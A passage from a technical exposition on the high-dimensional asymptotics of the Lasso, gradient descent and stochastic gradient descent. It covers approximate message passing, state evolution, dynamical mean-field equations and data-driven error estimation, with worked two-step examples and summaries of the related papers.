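The distance to the limit shrinks by a factor of about ten per step, so three steps are enough for most purposes. At the fixed point, 8.6% of the entries pass the threshold. This gives ω = 0.086/0.64 = 0.135 and λ = 1.21 × 0.865 = 1.05. By the risk theorem, the Lasso with penalty 1.05 has a mean squared error of about 0.106 on a large problem of this kind.

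That is a poor result, because estimating every coefficient as zero would give an error of 0.128. The threshold of 1.21 is larger than the true non-zero coefficients, so a coefficient of 1 passes only if the noise pushes it upwards. In *The LASSO risk*, Bayati, Bento and Montanari use the same theorem to derive formulas for how often coefficients pass. The share of true zeros that the Lasso makes non-zero tends to 2Φ(−α), here 4.6%. The share of true non-zeros that it finds tends to Φ(1/τ* − α) + Φ(−1/τ* − α), here 36%.

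A lower threshold, α = 1.5, gives a lower error. The recursion settles at τ*² ≈ 0.350, which corresponds to λ ≈ 0.62 and a mean squared error of 0.096. The Lasso then selects 58% of the non-zero coefficients, but it also gives non-zero estimates for 13% of the zero coefficients. The predicted error is nearly flat around this point and rises again at much smaller values of λ, as more noise passes the threshold.

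### Simulations on random and real matrices

Bayati and Montanari tested the error formula on the same distribution of coefficients and the same δ and σ². They used problems with 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 coefficients and several penalties between 0 and 2. For each problem they drew new coefficients and new noise, computed the Lasso solution, and plotted its error against the predicted curve. There were four kinds of data matrix:

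- Independent Gaussian entries, as in the theorem.
- Entries equal to +1/√n or −1/√n with equal probability.
- Blocks taken from 2,253 measurements of the expression levels of 7,077 genes.
- Blocks taken from 1,932 hospital records with 4,833 yes-or-no features, such as diagnoses and medications, of which only 3.1% were non-zero.

The columns of the gene and hospital matrices were standardised. The agreement was already good with a few hundred coefficients, the deviations were consistent with statistical fluctuation, and the four plots were hard to tell apart. The agreement for the gene and hospital matrices is surprising, since real features are correlated in ways that the theorem does not allow.

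An earlier version of the experiment, by Bayati, Bento and Montanari, used δ = 0.5 and 40 values of λ. On the hospital data, they repeated each simulation 20 times to get error bars, and compared the formulas above with the measured error, the share of zeros made non-zero and the share of non-zeros found. The follow-up paper by Donoho and colleagues drew the coefficients from bell-shaped distributions with tails of different weights, so none were exactly zero. Across 147 combinations of tail weight, δ and λ, with 500 coefficients and 200 random problems each, the median Lasso errors varied by more than a factor of ten and the predictions tracked them closely.

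In the gene and hospital experiments, Bayati and Montanari used real matrices but simulated the coefficients and the noise so that they could measure the error. They therefore also knew the distribution of B and the value of σ², which the formula takes as inputs. An analyst predicting a real outcome knows neither, and needs to estimate both before choosing the λ that minimizes the predicted curve.

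These simulations also test only the final Lasso error. Bayati and Montanari obtained the solutions from two general-purpose solvers, CVX and OWLQN, whose intermediate steps are unrelated to the recursion. A good match on gene-expression data is therefore evidence for the fixed point τ*, but it doesn't show whether AMP on that matrix would have had the predicted error after two steps or ten, or would have converged at all. Donoho and colleagues did compare predicted and actual errors step by step, but they used randomly generated matrices.

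## Gradient descent on the training loss

Gradient descent has no Onsager term, so the theorem that Bayati and Montanari proved for AMP does not cover it. For least squares, with γ for the step size, the update is

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + γXᵀ(y − Xbₜ).

If the matrix were new at every step, the new error would be 1 − γ times the old error plus γ times Gaussian noise of variance σ² + mₜ/δ, where mₜ is the mean squared error of bₜ. That gives

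mₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)²mₜ + γ²(σ² + mₜ/δ).

On a real data set, this recursion is correct only for the first step. State evolution still gives the exact answer, because every gradient descent iterate is a combination of vectors that AMP would compute from the same data.

### Two steps by hand

Take the same setting as in the earlier example with a linear denoiser: twice as many observations as coefficients (δ = 2), coefficients of variance 1 and σ² = 0.25. Gradient descent starts from b₀ = 0 with γ = 0.5, so its first iterate is b₁ = 0.5Xᵀy. The vector Xᵀy is also s₀, AMP's first estimate before denoising, which equals β plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.75. A typical coefficient of b₁ therefore behaves like 0.5B + 0.5G₀, and its mean squared error is

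m₁ = 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 0.75 = 0.4375.

The fresh-matrix recursion gives the same number for the first step, because b₀ = 0 does not depend on X. For the second step it gives 0.25 × 0.4375 + 0.25 × (0.25 + 0.4375/2) = 0.2266.

To get the true value, imagine running AMP on the same data with the denoiser η(x) = 0.5x. Its first estimate is again b₁ = 0.5s₀. Its Onsager coefficient is 0.5/δ = 0.25, so the next step computes

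r₁ = y − Xb₁ + 0.25y

s₁ = b₁ + Xᵀ(y − Xb₁) + 0.25s₀.

The middle term of s₁ is the direction in which gradient descent moves next. Since b₁ = 0.5s₀, this direction equals s₁ − 0.75s₀, and

b₂ = b₁ + 0.5(s₁ − 0.75s₀) = 0.5s₁ + 0.125s₀.

This identity is plain algebra and holds for any matrix. Nobody has to run AMP in practice, because only its known distribution matters. State evolution gives the noise in s₀ a variance of 0.75 and the noise in s₁ a variance of 0.25 + 0.4375/2 = 0.46875. For the covariance, the errors of the two estimates are D₀ = −B and D₁ = −0.5B + 0.5G₀, so E[G₀G₁] = 0.25 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5. The error in a coefficient of b₂ then behaves like −0.375B + 0.5G₁ + 0.125G₀, and

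m₂ = 0.1406 + 0.1172 + 0.0117 + 0.0625 = 0.3320.

The last term comes from the covariance. The fresh-matrix recursion is too low by about a third because it leaves out the quarter of y that Xb₁ already contains, since b₁ was computed from the same X and y. The residual is therefore smaller than it would be on new data, and the second step makes less progress. On average, b₂ recovers 62.5% of each coefficient, compared with 75% for a fresh matrix.

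Least-squares gradient descent is linear in y, so random matrix theory offers an independent check. With A = XᵀX, two steps give

b₂ − β = −(I − ½A)²β + ½(2I − ½A)Xᵀε.

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues of A. For δ = 2, the averages of their first four powers are 1, 1.5, 2.75 and 5.625. The coefficients contribute the average of (1 − λ/2)⁴ over the eigenvalues λ, which is 1 − 2 + 2.25 − 1.375 + 0.3516 = 0.2266. The noise contributes 0.0625 × (4 − 3 + 0.6875) = 0.1055. The sum is 0.3320, as before. (The first part equals the fresh-matrix prediction only by coincidence.)

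The same eigenvalue calculation gives the later steps.

| Step t | Mean squared error of gradient descent | Fresh-matrix recursion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| 2 | 0.332 | 0.227 |
| 3 | 0.303 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.296 | 0.118 |
| 5 | 0.299 | 0.107 |
| 6 | 0.306 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.345 | 0.100 |
| limit | 0.500 | 0.100 |

The fresh-matrix recursion settles at 0.1 because it assumes a new data set at every step. This is far below 0.281, the smallest error that any method can reach with this much data when the coefficients are normal. Real gradient descent reaches its lowest error after four steps, then starts to fit the noise, and its error rises towards the least-squares error of 0.5. The one-number recursion can't reproduce this rise.

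### The same reduction for other algorithms

The eigenvalue check works only for linear updates. The change of variables does not have this restriction. Celentano, Montanari and Wu (2020), in *The estimation error of general first order methods*, define a general first-order method as an algorithm that keeps some vectors of length n and some of length p and updates them in two ways. It may multiply by X or Xᵀ, and it may apply a function to each row of the vectors it already has:

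vₜ₊₁ = Xᵀ Fₜ(u₁, …, uₜ; y) + F̃ₜ(v₁, …, vₜ)

uₜ = X Gₜ(v₁, …, vₜ) + G̃ₜ(u₁, …, uₜ₋₁; y).

Gradient descent fits this form, as do AMP, proximal gradient methods such as iterative soft thresholding, and accelerated versions of gradient descent, which reuse earlier iterates. Newton's method does not, because it has to solve a linear system at each step.

Celentano and colleagues prove that every such method with Lipschitz functions is an AMP algorithm followed by some row-wise post-processing. In the linear model the argument is short. Let the AMP estimate depend on all earlier pre-denoising estimates, bₜ = gₜ(s₀, …, sₜ₋₁). The residual then needs one correction for each earlier step:

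rₜ = y − Xbₜ + Σₖ cₜₖ rₖ, with cₜₖ = (1/δ)⟨∂gₜ/∂sₖ⟩ and k running from 0 to t − 1

sₜ = bₜ + Xᵀrₜ.

Because Xᵀrₖ = sₖ − bₖ, the gradient direction is

Xᵀ(y − Xbₜ) = (sₜ − bₜ) − Σₖ cₜₖ(sₖ − bₖ).

Everything on the right is a function of s₀, …, sₜ. The original algorithm therefore applies a row-wise function to AMP's estimates, whatever it does with its gradient. We take that function as gₜ₊₁ and repeat the argument for the next step. State evolution gives the joint distribution of s₀, …, sₜ, from which the error of the original algorithm follows.

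The prediction after t steps requires all the covariances between steps and all the coefficients cₜₖ, not just a single effective noise τₜ². The same is true of plain iterative soft thresholding. For generalised linear models, the vectors of length n must be rewritten in the same way, and sₜ is then centred on a multiple of β that the recursion also provides. The reduction also gives a lower bound on the error of every first-order method, since none can do better than the best AMP algorithm.

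### Equations for the whole path

With a small step size, gradient descent takes many steps to get anywhere, and the tables of covariances and coefficients become large. In the limit of infinitely small steps, they turn into functions of two times. The algorithm becomes gradient flow,

db(t)/dt = −Xᵀℓ(Xb(t), y),

where ℓ is the derivative of the loss on one observation with respect to its fitted value. For squared error, ℓ is the fitted value minus the observation.

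Physicists have described such flows since the early 1980s with dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), which replaces the p interacting coefficients with a random path for one typical coefficient. Celentano, Cheng and Montanari (2026), in *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data*, a paper first posted in 2021, proved the equations for a wide class of flows. With entries of variance 1/n, and without a penalty, they are

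db(t)/dt = −Γ(t)b(t) − ∫₀ᵗ K(t,s) b(s) ds + H(t)B + U(t)

f(t) = W(t) − (1/δ) ∫₀ᵗ R(t,s) ℓ(s) ds.

Here b(t) is the path of a typical coefficient whose true value is B, and f(t) is the path of a typical fitted value, an entry of Xb(t). The quantity ℓ(s) is the loss derivative at f(s) for an observation that depends on f∗, a typical entry of Xβ, and on the noise. A ridge penalty of strength λ adds −λb(t) to the first equation.

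U and W are independent Gaussian processes with mean zero, and their covariances come from the equations themselves:

E[U(t)U(s)] = E[ℓ(t)ℓ(s)]

E[W(t)W(s)] = E[b(t)b(s)]/δ and E[W(t)f∗] = E[b(t)B]/δ.

These averages are the correlation functions. They play the part that the covariances between steps play in state evolution.

R and K are response functions. R(t,s) is the average change in b(t) after a small push to U at the earlier time s, and K(t,s) is the average change in ℓ(t) after a small push to W at time s. Γ(t) is the average second derivative of the loss. H(t) measures how strongly the data pull a coefficient towards its true value. It equals minus the average change in ℓ(t) after a small push to f∗.

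The two integrals are the memory terms. Coefficient j affects every fitted value through column j of X, and the loss derivatives carry this effect back to coefficient j through the same column. The integral over K sums this feedback from all earlier times. The integral over R sums the corresponding feedback for one observation, whose fitted value depends on how all the coefficients have responded to it.

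The two-step example shows the second memory term in its simplest form. After one step, the response of a coefficient is 0.5 and the first loss derivative is −y, so the fitted value f₁ = W₁ + 0.25y contains a quarter of its own observation. The prediction for a new observation would behave like W₁ alone, so training error differs from prediction error. The average squared residual on the training data is 0.266, while the expected squared error on a new observation is 0.469.

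A numerical solver divides time into short steps and computes the correlation and response functions from the earliest time onwards, since each value depends only on earlier ones. The amount of computation does not depend on n or p. With squared error, every process is Gaussian, so these functions are all the solver needs. For other losses, it has to simulate many paths f(t) and average over them.

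### Least squares and the eigenvalues of XᵀX

For squared error Γ(t) = 1, and the true value enters only through the error h(t) = B − b(t):

dh(t)/dt = −h(t) − ∫₀ᵗ K(t,s) h(s) ds − U(t).

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, show how these equations contain the Marchenko–Pastur law. The response R(t,s) depends only on the elapsed time t − s. It equals the average of exp(−λ(t − s)) over the eigenvalues λ of XᵀX. Its Laplace transform R̂(z) solves a quadratic equation,

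zR̂ = 1 − R̂/(1 + R̂/δ),

and its solution determines the density of the eigenvalues. Setting z = 0 for δ > 1 gives R̂ = δ/(δ − 1), the factor by which interference multiplies the error of least squares.

The eigenvalues also set the speed of learning. With more observations than coefficients, the smallest eigenvalue is (1 − 1/√δ)². At δ = 2 this is 0.086, so the error in the slowest directions takes about 12 units of time, or 23 steps of size 0.5, to fall by a factor of e. With fewer observations than coefficients, the response levels off at 1 − δ, because the data don't constrain that fraction of directions. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's simulations with 1,000 coefficients, the theory accurately described the response, eigenvalue density and test loss.

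They also prove that without noise in the observations the test error of this flow never rises, so the later increase in the table above is entirely due to σ². Averaging estimates fitted on independent data sets shrinks only the random part of the error. In the two-step example the bias contributes 0.141 to the error and the random part 0.191, so averaging ten independent fits would reduce the error from 0.332 to about 0.160.

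### When there are many observations per coefficient

A natural simplification is to replace the gradient by its expected value. Celentano and colleagues compare the full equations with this simpler flow. To make the comparison fair, hold the signal-to-noise ratio of a single observation fixed while δ grows. With entries of variance 1/n, this means that σ² falls in proportion to 1/δ. The Gaussian term U is then of size 1/√δ and the memory terms are smaller by a factor of order 1/δ. What remains is

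db(t)/dt = −Γ(t)b(t) + H(t)B.

For squared error this is db/dt = B − b, with solution b(t) = (1 − e⁻ᵗ)B. Each coefficient converges smoothly to its true value, and the model does not overfit.

The missing term U arises because the gradient on a finite data set fluctuates around its expected value. The memory arises because the other coefficients depend on the past values of any single coefficient and affect its future. Once X and y are fixed, the full vector b(t) determines its own future, but the present value of one coefficient is not enough to determine that coefficient's future.

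### Two proofs

Celentano and colleagues start from the change of variables to AMP. They divide time into steps of size γ, rewrite the resulting algorithm as AMP plus post-processing, and apply state evolution, which gives a complete prediction for gradient descent with a fixed step size. Letting γ go to zero is harder, because the number of steps grows without limit and the accumulated error could too. They show that the map from a guess for the correlation and response functions to an updated guess is a contraction in a suitable space of functions, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. The equations therefore have exactly one solution, and the discrete predictions approach it.

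Their basic theorem requires noise that is independent of X, but the observations y depend on X. They therefore add β as a constant column next to b(t), so that y becomes a function of independent noise and the product of X with the enlarged state.

The result holds on any fixed time interval as n and p go to infinity. It requires the derivative of the loss to be Lipschitz and to have Lipschitz derivatives. Celentano and colleagues show that if the solution converges exponentially fast, its limit satisfies a closed set of equations. With a convex loss, these are the equations for the minimiser of the training loss, under mild conditions. They prove that the solution does converge exponentially fast if the loss is strongly convex and δ > 1, or if it is convex with a ridge penalty. Whether it does so for non-convex losses is an open question, and physicists expect other kinds of long-run behaviour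 there.

Dandi and colleagues take a different route, and do not pass through AMP. They start from one fitted value, f = Σⱼ Xᵢⱼbⱼ. If row i of X were independent of the estimates, this sum would be Gaussian with the variance of W, and there would be no memory term. To find the correction, they set the single entry Xᵢⱼ to zero, see how bⱼ changes, and expand in powers of Xᵢⱼ:

- The part of bⱼ that ignores Xᵢⱼ produces the Gaussian term W.
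- The first-order part contributes Xᵢⱼ² times the response of bⱼ to the loss derivative of observation i. Summed over j, this becomes 1/δ times the average response, which is the memory term.
- The remaining parts add up to something of order 1/√n.

This is the cavity method from physics, and it resembles Schniter's derivation of the Onsager term. Schniter assumed independence, whereas Dandi and colleagues prove that changing Xᵢⱼ can change bⱼ at a rate of order 1 but changes any other coefficient at a rate of at most order 1/√n. The variance of the Gaussian part includes about p² cross terms between different coefficients. Each has a weight of 1/n² and contains two of these small rates, so their total is of order 1/n and vanishes as n grows. The dependence between the entries of X and the coefficients they multiply therefore does not affect this variance in the limit. The same proof covers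 AMP, where the Onsager term cancels the memory term.

### Individual coefficients

These theorems describe averages over all coefficients, so a particular coefficient, such as the effect of one genetic marker, could still behave differently from the rest. For gradient descent with a ridge penalty and a possibly non-convex loss, Han (2025) proves in *Entrywise dynamics and universality of general first order methods* that the error of each coefficient is approximately normal. The mean of this error is a fixed multiple of the coefficient's true value, and the recursion gives both the multiple and the variance.

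In the two-step example, b₂(j) − βⱼ is therefore approximately normal with mean −0.375βⱼ and variance 0.191, for every j. If a coefficient's true value is 2, its estimate after two steps averages 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.44.

Unlike the earlier theorems, Han's also gives an explicit error bound for finite n, though the bound weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. The matrix need not be Gaussian. Its entries may also have different variances, and the bias and variance then differ from one coefficient to the next.

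### Estimating the error from the data

An analyst who only wants to know when to stop does not need σ² or the distribution of B, just the prediction error of each iterate on the data at hand. The training error is no guide, because it keeps falling. In the worked example:

| Step t | Training error | Expected squared error on a new observation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.266 | 0.469 |
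| 2 | 0.194 | 0.416 |
| 3 | 0.168 | 0.402 |
| 4 | 0.154 | 0.398 |
| 6 | 0.141 | 0.403 |
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.423 |
| limit | 0.125 | 0.500 |

Holding out part of the data would give an unbiased estimate of the test error but leave fewer observations for training. Here, holding out a fifth of the observations would reduce δ from 2 to 1.6 and make every iterate worse. Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids this loss, but a direct implementation needs n parallel runs of gradient descent.

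The memory term offers a cheaper way. A fitted value differs from a prediction on new data only by its memory of its own observation, and that memory is a known combination of earlier residuals. Subtracting it from the fitted values leaves residuals that have the right size. For least-squares gradient descent the corrected residual is

rₜ = (y − Xbₜ) + (γ/δ) Σₖ aₜ₋₁₋ₖ (y − Xbₖ), with k running from 0 to t − 1,

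where aⱼ is the average of (1 − γλ)ʲ over the eigenvalues λ of XᵀX, a number that anyone can compute from the data matrix. After two steps the weights on the residuals of steps 2, 1 and 0 are 1, 0.25 and 0.125. The average square of the corrected residuals tends to 0.416, the true prediction error, while the raw residuals give 0.194. Neither σ² nor the distribution of B appears in the calculation.

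Bellec and Tan (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for iterative algorithms in linear models*, prove that estimates of this form work for a large class of algorithms, including accelerated gradient descent and both plain and accelerated iterative soft thresholding. The estimate for step t is the average square of a weighted sum of the residuals up to that step, with weights that depend on the algorithm and are computed from the data. For Gaussian rows, possibly with correlated features, the estimate is within order 1/√n of the true error at any fixed step. Choosing the step with the smallest estimate gives a data-driven stopping time. The method also handles averages of several iterates.

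The simulations use synthetic data generated from the model that the theory assumes, so they test whether the asymptotic formulas hold at finite size, but not whether the model describes real data. In several settings the true error first falls and then rises, and the estimates track it closely enough to locate the minimum.

In the worked example with n = 1,000, the estimated error at step 4 has a standard deviation of about 0.018, while the true errors at steps 3 to 6 differ by only 0.005. This makes the best step hard to locate exactly, though comparing neighbouring steps is easier than these numbers suggest because their estimates share much of their noise. Choosing step 3 or step 6 instead of step 4 would raise the true error by at most about 0.005.

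Han and Xu (2024), in *Gradient descent inference in empirical risk minimization*, extend the idea beyond the linear model to any model in which each observation depends on one linear combination of the features plus noise, and they allow non-convex losses. The response functions then have no simple formula, so Han and Xu estimate them by running an extra computation alongside gradient descent. At each step it updates two tables of correction coefficients, one for the model coefficients and one for the fitted values. The second table yields an estimate of the prediction error at every step, under any sufficiently regular measure of error. These results do not require gradient descent to converge, which matters for non-convex losses, where it might not reach a minimiser.

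*Generalization Error Estimation for Primal–Dual Algorithms in Non-Smooth Regression* (2026) extends error estimation to primal–dual algorithms, which can handle non-smooth losses such as the absolute error.

### Confidence intervals from an unfinished run

The corrected residual has a second use. Gradient descent that stops early shrinks every coefficient towards zero, so its iterates are biased. Adding Xᵀrₜ to bₜ removes the bias, just as it does in AMP. In the two-step example,

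b₂ + Xᵀr₂ = β + Gaussian noise of variance 0.416.

For squared loss in the linear model, Han and Xu prove that the variance at every step equals the expected squared error on a new observation. Bellec and Tan construct confidence intervals for single coefficients from any iterate. An analyst can therefore compute the width of these intervals from the estimated prediction error.

Stopping at the best step thus gives the shortest intervals as well as the best predictions. In the example, a 95% interval extends 1.24 on either side of the estimate at step 4, compared with 1.39 for the fully converged least-squares solution. Outside the linear model, the corrected iterate is centred on an unknown multiple of β. Han and Xu can estimate the variance from the data in general, but they need the structure of the particular model to estimate the multiple.

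### Early stopping compared with a ridge penalty

Stopping early and adding a ridge penalty both shrink the estimate, most strongly in the directions where XᵀX has small eigenvalues. In the worked example, the best early-stopped iterate has a mean squared error of 0.296, about 5% higher than the best ridge estimate's 0.281. According to *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025), Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani showed in 2019 that for certain dense signals the risk of well-stopped gradient descent is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression.

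The 2025 paper combines the two methods by running gradient descent on the least-squares loss plus a ridge penalty. When the penalty is tuned optimally, the prediction error falls at every iteration towards that of an optimal benchmark. The analyst then has to choose the strength of the penalty, but no longer has to find a turning point and can run the algorithm for as long as the available computing time allows.

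## Stochastic gradient descent with reused data

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random subset of the rows of X, called a batch. Each step requires less computation than a step of full gradient descent, but is noisier. In most applications SGD passes over the data many times, so it computes gradients on rows that have already influenced the estimate. A prediction of its error has to account for both the random choice of rows and their reuse.

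### The batch as a random weight on each row

Suppose each row enters the batch at each step with probability q, independently of everything else. Let χₜ(i) be 1/q if row i is in the batch at step t, and 0 otherwise. For least squares, SGD with step size γ is

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + γXᵀ[χₜ ⊙ (y − Xbₜ)],

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The weights average 1, so the average over all possible batches is an ordinary gradient descent step.

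The weights do not depend on X, and they act on each row separately. SGD is therefore a general first-order method whose row-wise function changes at random from step to step, and the reduction to AMP still works. Gerbelot, Troiani and colleagues (2022), in *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods*, prove the resulting equations more directly, by conditioning X on the iterates so far. In the notation of the previous section, and without a penalty, they are

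bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + γ[−Γₜbₜ − Σₖ K(t,k)bₖ + HₜB + Uₜ]

fₜ = Wₜ − (γ/δ) Σₖ R(t,k) χₖ ℓₖ,

with both sums over k < t. Here χₖ is the weight of a typical row, and R(t,k) now refers to a push to the coefficient in the update at step k. The weights enter as follows:

- The noise Uₜ has variance E[ℓₜ²]/q, so smaller batches make it larger. Its covariance between steps s < t is E[χₛℓₛℓₜ], with no further factor of 1/q for step t, because the weight at step t is independent of everything before it.
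- A fitted value remembers only the steps at which its row was in the batch. Rows with different histories therefore have residuals of different sizes.
- K(t,k) now measures the response of χₜℓₜ, so only rows in both batches contribute.

Γₜ is still the average second derivative of the loss, since the weight at step t averages out.

### Two steps with half the rows

The earlier example had δ = 2, coefficients with variance 1, σ² = 0.25 and γ = 0.5. If each batch now contains about half of the rows, then q = 0.5 and each selected row has weight 2.

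The first step gives b₁ = 0.5B + 0.5U₀, where U₀ has variance 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. The mean squared error of b₁ is 0.625, compared with 0.4375 for a full-gradient step. The fitted value of a row in the first batch is W₁ + 0.5y, and its average squared residual is 0.25. The fitted value of any other row is W₁, and its average squared residual is 0.5625, which equals the prediction error on a new observation because SGD has not yet used that row.

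The second batch contains both kinds of row. The recursion gives b₂ = 0.625B + 0.25U₀ + 0.5U₁, where U₁ has variance 0.8125 and covariance 0.125 with U₀. The mean squared error is 0.469.

For least squares there is again an independent check through the eigenvalues λ of XᵀX. A random batch adds an error with mean zero to the full gradient, and later steps shrink this error as they would shrink any other. If Lₖ is the average squared residual over all rows at step k, and gⱼ is the average of λ(1 − γλ)²ʲ, the mean squared error is

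(error of gradient descent after t steps) + γ²(1/q − 1) Σₖ gₜ₋₁₋ₖ Lₖ.

At t = 2 this is 0.332 + 0.25 × (0.406 + 0.1875 × 0.75) = 0.469. The same formula gives the values at later steps. The last column of the table assumes new rows at every step.

| Step t | Full gradient descent | SGD, half the rows per step | SGD with new rows at every step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
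| 1 | 0.438 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.332 | 0.469 | 0.438 |
| 3 | 0.303 | 0.409 | 0.344 |
| 4 | 0.296 | 0.385 | 0.297 |
| limit | 0.500 | 0.558 | 0.250 |

The added term is never negative, so in this model SGD is never better than gradient descent after the same number of steps with the same step size. SGD also does not settle at the least-squares solution, because with δ > 1 the residuals never reach zero and the batches keep adding noise.

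### One pass over the data

The memory disappears if SGD never sees a row twice. One-pass SGD, also known as online SGD, takes the rows one at a time:

bₖ₊₁ = bₖ + κxₖ(yₖ − xₖ·bₖ),

where κ is the step size for a single example. The row xₖ is independent of bₖ, so the residual has variance σ² + m/δ, where m is the current mean squared error. If s is the share of the n rows used so far, expanding the square gives

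dm/ds = −2κm + κ²(σ² + m/δ).

The first term is the progress towards β, and the second is the noise from moving along a single random row. In the running example with κ = 1, the error falls from 1 to 0.353 over one pass. The equation is not valid after s = 1 because no unseen rows are left. If it stayed valid, the error would keep falling to 0.167.

In a generalised linear model, one number is not enough. Statistical physicists in the 1990s derived a closed system of equations for the average of b² and the average of bB, which together determine the prediction error. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, recover this system from the equations for reused data. They let n/p grow while the number of steps stays proportional to p, so the chance of drawing a given row twice goes to zero. Several terms then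 vanish:

- The memory term in the fitted value vanishes, leaving f = W. Training error and prediction error are then the same.
- The kernel K vanishes, because no row carries the effect of an earlier step into a later one.
- The correlation between the noise at different times vanishes, and U becomes white noise with a variance proportional to E[ℓ²].

Γ and H remain, leaving a memoryless equation for one coefficient, driven by white noise. Its terms depend only on the current distribution of b and B. With a ridge penalty, it is enough to track the physicists' two averages, while other smooth penalties require tracking the whole distribution.

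Losing the memory can also make some problems unlearnable. Let z be x·β, scaled to have variance 1, and suppose that y = sin z − e^(−1/2) z. Then y is uncorrelated with z. Fan and Wang show that in such a case, one-pass SGD on squared loss, started independently of β, learns nothing about β from any fixed multiple of p examples. With reused data and a suitable non-linear model, SGD starts to learn β almost at once. The first visit to a row shifts its fitted value by an amount that depends on y, so the loss derivative at the second visit contains higher powers of y, some of which are correlated with z.

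### Small batches and random visit times

Gerbelot and colleagues require each batch to be a fixed fraction of the data, which poorly describes batches of 32 rows from a million. With batches that small, the number of steps in one pass grows with n, but their theorem covers only a fixed number of steps.

Fan and Wang prove a limit for SGD with reused data. They allow batches of any size from one row up to a multiple of nᵃ with a < 1, drawn uniformly at random at each step, and hold the step size per example, κ, fixed. They measure training time in passes over the data. In one pass's worth of steps, the number of times SGD samples a given row has a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so about 37% of the rows are never sampled and 26% are sampled more than once.

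To match gradient flow, let one pass take κ units of time. The typical fitted value is then

f(t) = W(t) − (κ/δ) Σₛ R(t,s) ℓ(s),

where the sum is over the random times s < t at which SGD visits the row, and ℓ(s) is the loss derivative just before the visit. For least squares, each visit multiplies the row's residual by 1 − κ/δ. In the two-step example κ/δ is 0.5, and the first visit halves the residual.

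The limit depends on κ, not on the exponent a. When the algorithm averages the gradient over the batch, as is usual, κ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. In Fan and Wang's simulations, batches of n^(1/3) rows and single rows gave closely matching curves. As κ goes to zero, the algorithm visits each row more often but with a smaller effect each time, so the randomness of the visits averages out and the equations reduce to those of gradient flow.

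### Stochastic gradient flow

A common simplification replaces SGD with a continuous random process called stochastic gradient flow. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, derive its equations. With entries of variance 1/n, the process is

db(t) = −Xᵀℓ(t) dt + √κ Σᵢ xᵢℓᵢ(t) dMᵢ(t),

where the M's are independent Brownian motions, one for each row. To leading order, its increments have the same mean and covariance as SGD steps with small batches. The typical fitted value becomes

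f(t) = W(t) − (1/δ) ∫₀ᵗ R(t,s) ℓ(s) (ds + √κ dM(s)).

This equation differs from the one for gradient flow only in the term with dM(s), where M is a single Brownian motion that replaces the random visits. In the equation for b, the Gaussian noise gains a white-noise part with variance κE[ℓ²] per unit time, and the kernel K gains a correction from Stein's lemma.

Nishiyama and Imaizumi follow the proof by Celentano and colleagues for gradient flow. The AMP theorem does not cover the unbounded increments of the Brownian motions, so they truncate the increments and bound the resulting error. They assume that the entries of X are independent with light tails, though not necessarily Gaussian, and that the loss derivative and its first two derivatives are Lipschitz. For squared loss, they prove the result on any fixed time interval. For other losses with κ > 0, they prove it only up to some finite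 time, which gets shorter in their estimate as κ grows. They expect this restriction to be an artefact of the proof. Fan and Wang prove a limit for the same process on any fixed interval, under somewhat different conditions.

Three earlier theories follow as special cases. Setting κ = 0 gives gradient flow, and letting the amount of data go to infinity gives the equations of one-pass SGD. For linear regression the equations reduce to a pair that Courtney Paquette and colleagues had derived from random matrix theory:

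L(t) = L₀(t) + (κ/δ) ∫₀ᵗ A₂(t − s) L(s) ds

m(t) = m₀(t) + κ ∫₀ᵗ A₁(t − s) L(s) ds.

L is the training error, m is the mean squared error of the coefficients, and L₀ and m₀ are their values under gradient flow. Aᵢ(t) is the average of λⁱe^(−2λt) over the eigenvalues λ of XᵀX. As in the discrete formula above, batch noise enters in proportion to the current training error and then decays. The first equation can be solved numerically forwards in time and the result substituted into the second.

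The integral of A₂ over all times is ½, so the training error stays bounded only if κ < 2δ. Considering a single row gives the same threshold, because above it each visit makes that row's residual larger. In the running example with κ = 1, the training error levels off at 0.167 and the mean squared error at 0.583, compared with 0.125 and 0.5 for gradient flow. When δ < 1, both gradient flow and SGD with κ < 2δ drive the training error to zero, and the SGD noise decays to zero as well.

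### Where the flow and SGD part ways

Random visits and Brownian motion have the same mean and variance but different distributions. In linear regression, the averages of b², bB and the squared residuals depend only on the mean and variance. Fan and Wang prove that these averages, and hence the training and prediction errors, are the same for SGD and stochastic gradient flow, even when κ is not small. The pair of equations above is therefore exact for SGD in the limit. The distribution of the fitted values still differs. In a simulation with 8,000 rows, 10,000 coefficients and κ = 0.64, SGD and stochastic gradient flow agreed closely on the averages of b² and bB and on the training loss, but not on the share of fitted values between −1 and 1, as the theory for each process predicted.

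The errors also differ for other losses. Fan and Wang trained two non-convex models with κ = 2.4 for four passes, then continued with gradient flow until it converged. They used the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. With a tanh model, SGD and the flow drifted apart and came together again during the final phase, which suggests that the two had reached similar minima and were only fluctuating differently around them. With a sine model, the gap remained, and SGD ended with the larger overlap with β. The equations predicted this difference, so it was not due to chance in a single run. In the tanh model, the flow was accurate at a small step size, and its error grew with κ.

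### How well the predictions match simulations

Gerbelot and colleagues trained a classifier with 1,000 coefficients on 900 rows of data, using logistic loss and a ridge penalty. Each label was the sign of x·β. They varied the learning rate with batches of a fifth of the data, then varied the batch size at one learning rate. The predicted angle between the estimate and β, which determines the classification error, matched the simulations throughout. For a memoryless version with a new matrix at every step, even a single run with 50 rows and 100 coefficients was close to the prediction.

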